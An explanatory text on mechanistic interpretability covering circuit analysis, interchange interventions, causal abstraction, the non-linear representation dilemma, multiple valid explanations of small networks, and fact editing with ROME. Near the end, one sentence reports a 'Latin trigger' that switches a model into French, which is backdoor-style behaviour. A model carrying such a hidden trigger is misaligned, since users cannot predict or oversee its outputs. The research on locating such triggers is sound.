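Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a head that still attends to the previous occurrence of the current token is probably responding to repetition rather than to names.

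The S-inhibition heads posed a harder problem, because they could reduce attention to "John" in two ways. Their output could identify the name "John", or it could indicate that the repeated name came first in the sentence. In the office sentence, both signals point to the same word. They come apart if the first two names change places:

| Prompt | Repeated name | Place of its first occurrence |
|---|---|---|
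| John and Mary … John | John | First |
| Mary and John … John | John | Second |

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but takes the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the second. If the heads carry only the name, the model's answer should stay the same. If they carry only the position, the name movers should attend less to "Mary", the second name, and the model should answer "John".

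Wang and colleagues used prompts that left each signal intact, made it uninformative or reversed it. A simple formula fitted the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact, 0 when uninformative and −1 when reversed. The formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference. For the swap above, it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the wrong name should have the higher logit. The heads therefore carry both signals, and position has more than twice the effect of the name.

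The role of "backup name mover" has weaker support, since only four of the eight heads with that label resemble name movers.

### Prompts on which two accounts disagree

Swapping the names tests the two accounts because they predict different answers. Li and Webb (2026) built a similar test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* for a task that requires a model to link people to their attributes. For example, the right continuation of "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" is "friendly". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the model could not rely on what the words mean.

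A head that helps the model answer could carry either the slot (that the queried person belongs to the first pair) or the answer itself, "friendly". Li and Webb stored activations from this prompt and inserted them, one head at a time, into the final position of two other prompts.

| Prompt that receives the activation | Its right answer | Prediction if the head carries the slot | Prediction if the head carries the answer |
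|---|---|---|---|
| Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall | friendly |
| Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | tall | friendly |

The first row keeps the same correct answer in both prompts but swaps the slots. A head that carries "friendly" therefore changes nothing, while one that carries "first pair" makes the model answer "tall". The second row keeps the slot and changes the answer, so the predictions are reversed.

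Li and Webb trained a transformer with the same dimensions as GPT-2 small from scratch on this task, then ran the test on it. The slot effect came mainly from heads 0.3 and 0.6 in the first layer. The answer effect was spread over heads in layers 2 to 6, with the largest in head 5.7. The two kinds of information therefore pass through largely different heads. The slot heads also produced similar outputs whenever the slot was the same, regardless of which tokens filled it.

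This rules out the idea that heads 0.3 and 0.6 simply pass on the answer, but they could be carrying the position of the matching name rather than an abstract label for the pair. Every prompt had five tokens, so the first pair always occupied the first two positions, and a head carrying either kind of information would pass the test. Adding a varying number of filler tokens at the start would distinguish the two explanations. The result also comes from a small model trained on a single artificial task.

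Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, applied the same logic to the pretrained models Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The models saw three-token examples in which the last token repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB), and had to complete a new example. To find the heads that carry the rule, Wessel used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer. Pairs that kept the rule and changed the answer identified the heads that retrieve the final token.

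To test whether the first kind of head carries only the rule, Wessel then took these heads' activations from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with one. Sometimes the two prompts shared tokens, and sometimes they had the same rule but no tokens in common. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Model | No patch | Patch from a prompt with shared tokens | Patch from a prompt with no shared tokens |
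|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

Patching randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit changed accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points. In Llama, changing the tokens made no difference, as we would expect if the heads carry only the rule. In Gemma and Qwen, 69% and 52% of the improvement, respectively, remained when the tokens were changed, so their heads probably also carry information about the particular tokens.

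### Testing a whole algorithm

These tests ask about one variable at a time. Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues developed, extends them to a complete algorithm. The researcher does the following:

1. State an algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Choose an activation, or part of one, to correspond to each variable.
3. Run the network on a base input, but take one variable's activation from a run on a source input. This is an interchange intervention.
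4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If it is 100% for all the swaps the algorithm allows, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first calculates a + b and then adds c. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source, replacing the base's intermediate sum, 3, with the source's, 9, makes the algorithm output 9 + 3 = 12. If we swap the corresponding activation in the network, its output depends on what that activation carries.

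| What the swapped activation carries | Network's output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis over the other four. But if the source were (4, 5, 6), an activation carrying b + c would also give 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, including some on which the competing hypotheses disagree.

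The variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose the network's hidden layer has two neurons,

h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

and the output is h₁. Swapping h₁ gives 16 and swapping h₂ gives 6, so neither neuron corresponds to a + b. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals a + b, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals c. Changing the first combination from 3 to 9 while keeping the second at 3 gives h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6, and the output is 12 as predicted. DAS can search for such combinations.

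The same network fails the test for an algorithm that starts with b + c. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical hidden activations, so using either as the source must have the same effect. The algorithm predicts different outputs for the two sources, because b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

A third network shows how the method can mislead. Its hidden layer only copies the inputs, so the activation is (a, b, c), and a single final step adds all three. Swapping the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) replaces a + b and gives 12. Swapping the part along (0, 1, 1) replaces b + c and gives 13. Both algorithms therefore score 100%, although the network has not added anything by the hidden layer.

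The swaps show that the hidden layer carries a + b in a form the final step can use, but not that the layers before it computed the sum. The failure of b + c in the two-neuron network is more informative than the success of a + b because it shows that the network had already combined a and b.

### When any algorithm fits

All these examples use linear combinations of neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated alignments. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if alignments can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer can produce every output. The network must also be large enough to match the order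 of the algorithm's steps.

The copying network shows why. Suppose an algorithm splits a into its remainder when divided by 2 and the rest, then adds both parts to the other two inputs. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, swapping in the remainder from a = 4 changes the remainder from 1 to 0, so the algorithm gives 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. Given a spare neuron, a non-linear alignment can read a from the hidden layer, split it, make the swap, and write back a = 0. The network then also outputs 5, even though the alignment computed the remainder and the network did not.

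In general, an alignment with no limit on its complexity can recover the whole input from an activation, run the algorithm itself, and write back an activation that produces the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily training can find such alignments. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet a non-linear alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, this accuracy stayed near 100% throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at about step 3,000.

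With linear alignments, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues found a similar contrast in a smaller experiment, in which they trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way. Linear alignments worked much less well in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find earlier, but non-linear alignments removed that difference.

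The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the random models show that the problem also arises in practice outside the cases the proof covers. These models also suggest that testing an alignment on new names is a simple way to catch some false alignments. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, apparently because the alignment had learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a general variable. This test doesn't determine how complex an alignment should be.

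The usual answer is to restrict the search to linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks contain them. This only partly supports the restriction, because most searches have looked for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear alignments when there is reason to believe the features of interest are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

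A test is more convincing if it can fail on a network that gives the right answers. Li and Webb ran such a test on the ABA and ABB rules, estimating the average difference between activations under the two rules and adding it to try to change one rule into the other. In models whose training data used every token in both roles, this switched 98% of answers. In models trained with each token in a fixed role, almost no answers switched, although these models were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. The intervention distinguished two ways of solving the task that accuracy alone could not.

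### Many explanations of one small network

Even without complicated alignments, one network may have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways.

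Like Wang and colleagues, they first looked for circuits. They deleted every possible set of neurons and connections and checked whether the rest still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, in which every neuron corresponds to a logical operation, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to align them with it.

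Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations, presumably because it left less of the network unused.

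The counts exaggerate the disagreement in some respects. The full network is one of the 85 perfect circuits, so not all of them are competing explanations. A circuit also only had to give the right answer, not match the size of the network's output or respond as the full network does to the removal of another component. Wang and colleagues' tests of completeness and minimality would reject some of these circuits. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed every interchange intervention.

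No one knows whether the problem is as severe in language models. As a step towards realistic networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers but could not search the rest.

They discuss several responses. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. A researcher who does need one could demand the simplest, but in their experiments this criterion still left more than one explanation. Stricter criteria could require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Researchers can also combine different kinds of evidence, as Wang and colleagues did with attention, weights and altered prompts, so that an alternative account of the name movers would have to explain all of these results.

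### Editing facts where tracing points

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall this way. Their tracing experiments had pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, so they edited one of those MLPs with ROME (rank-one model editing).

ROME changes the matrix W that produces the MLP's output. Let k be the vector that W receives when the model reads the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and let v be an output that would make the model place the tower in Rome. The new matrix is

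W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

where C describes the vectors that W usually receives. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and including C keeps the change small for other typical inputs.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the original answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time. Meng and colleagues also tried editing at other layers and tokens. Edits in the middle layers at the last subject token worked best, which matched the average pattern from tracing.

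Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts the best layer for editing an individual fact. They traced each fact in GPT-J and edited it at different layers. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. If tracing were a useful guide, the correlation would be strongly positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

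They then made the editing task more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even when noise obscured the subject, which is what restoring an activation does in a tracing experiment. Tracing helped noticeably only in this version, and even there it explained just 3% or so more of the variation.

These results undermine the idea that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They concern differences between facts, and the calculation already accounts for the layer, so they cannot rule out that an average tracing curve points to a generally good region for editing, as Meng and colleagues found.

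One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and layer 10 adds nothing. Tracing would attribute the whole effect to layer 5. But editing layer 10 to add 6 to the logit of "Rome" would still change the answer, because both layers write to the same residual stream.

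Tracing also measures activations, while editing changes weights. A layer's activation can have a large effect because it passes on information that earlier weights produced. Imprecise tracing may contribute too, since noise inflates some effects and restoring several layers together makes it harder to tell which layer matters. These explanations could all be true, and the correlations do not show how much each contributes.

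Later work has questioned the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a chosen set of locations, and found a case in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. A successful edit therefore has to be compared with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere before it can count as evidence about location.

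Knowing what a component does may guide editing better than knowing how much it affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared editing components that have large effects on the output with editing those that retrieve facts about the subject. Edits to the retrieval components held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in another format, and they made it harder to retrain the model to recover the old information.

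Knowing exactly where a model carries a behaviour may not make it possible to change that behaviour without affecting others. Kulumba and colleagues found that the signal from the Latin trigger passed through only the last position in the text. Corrupting that position stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's other abilities, because normal predictions pass through it too.

An intervention is better evidence about a component's role if the proposed account also predicts which other components the intervention depends on. Wessel averaged the outputs of rule-related heads over prompts with ten examples, and added the resulting vector to Gemma 2-2B's residual stream on prompts with no examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 86%. If this vector supplies the rule, the model should still need its retrieval heads to find the right token, but should depend less on the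 heads that normally supply the rule. Disabling the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 13%, while disabling the rule-carrying heads cut it only to 65%. On the ABB rule, disabling the rule-carrying heads made almost no difference.
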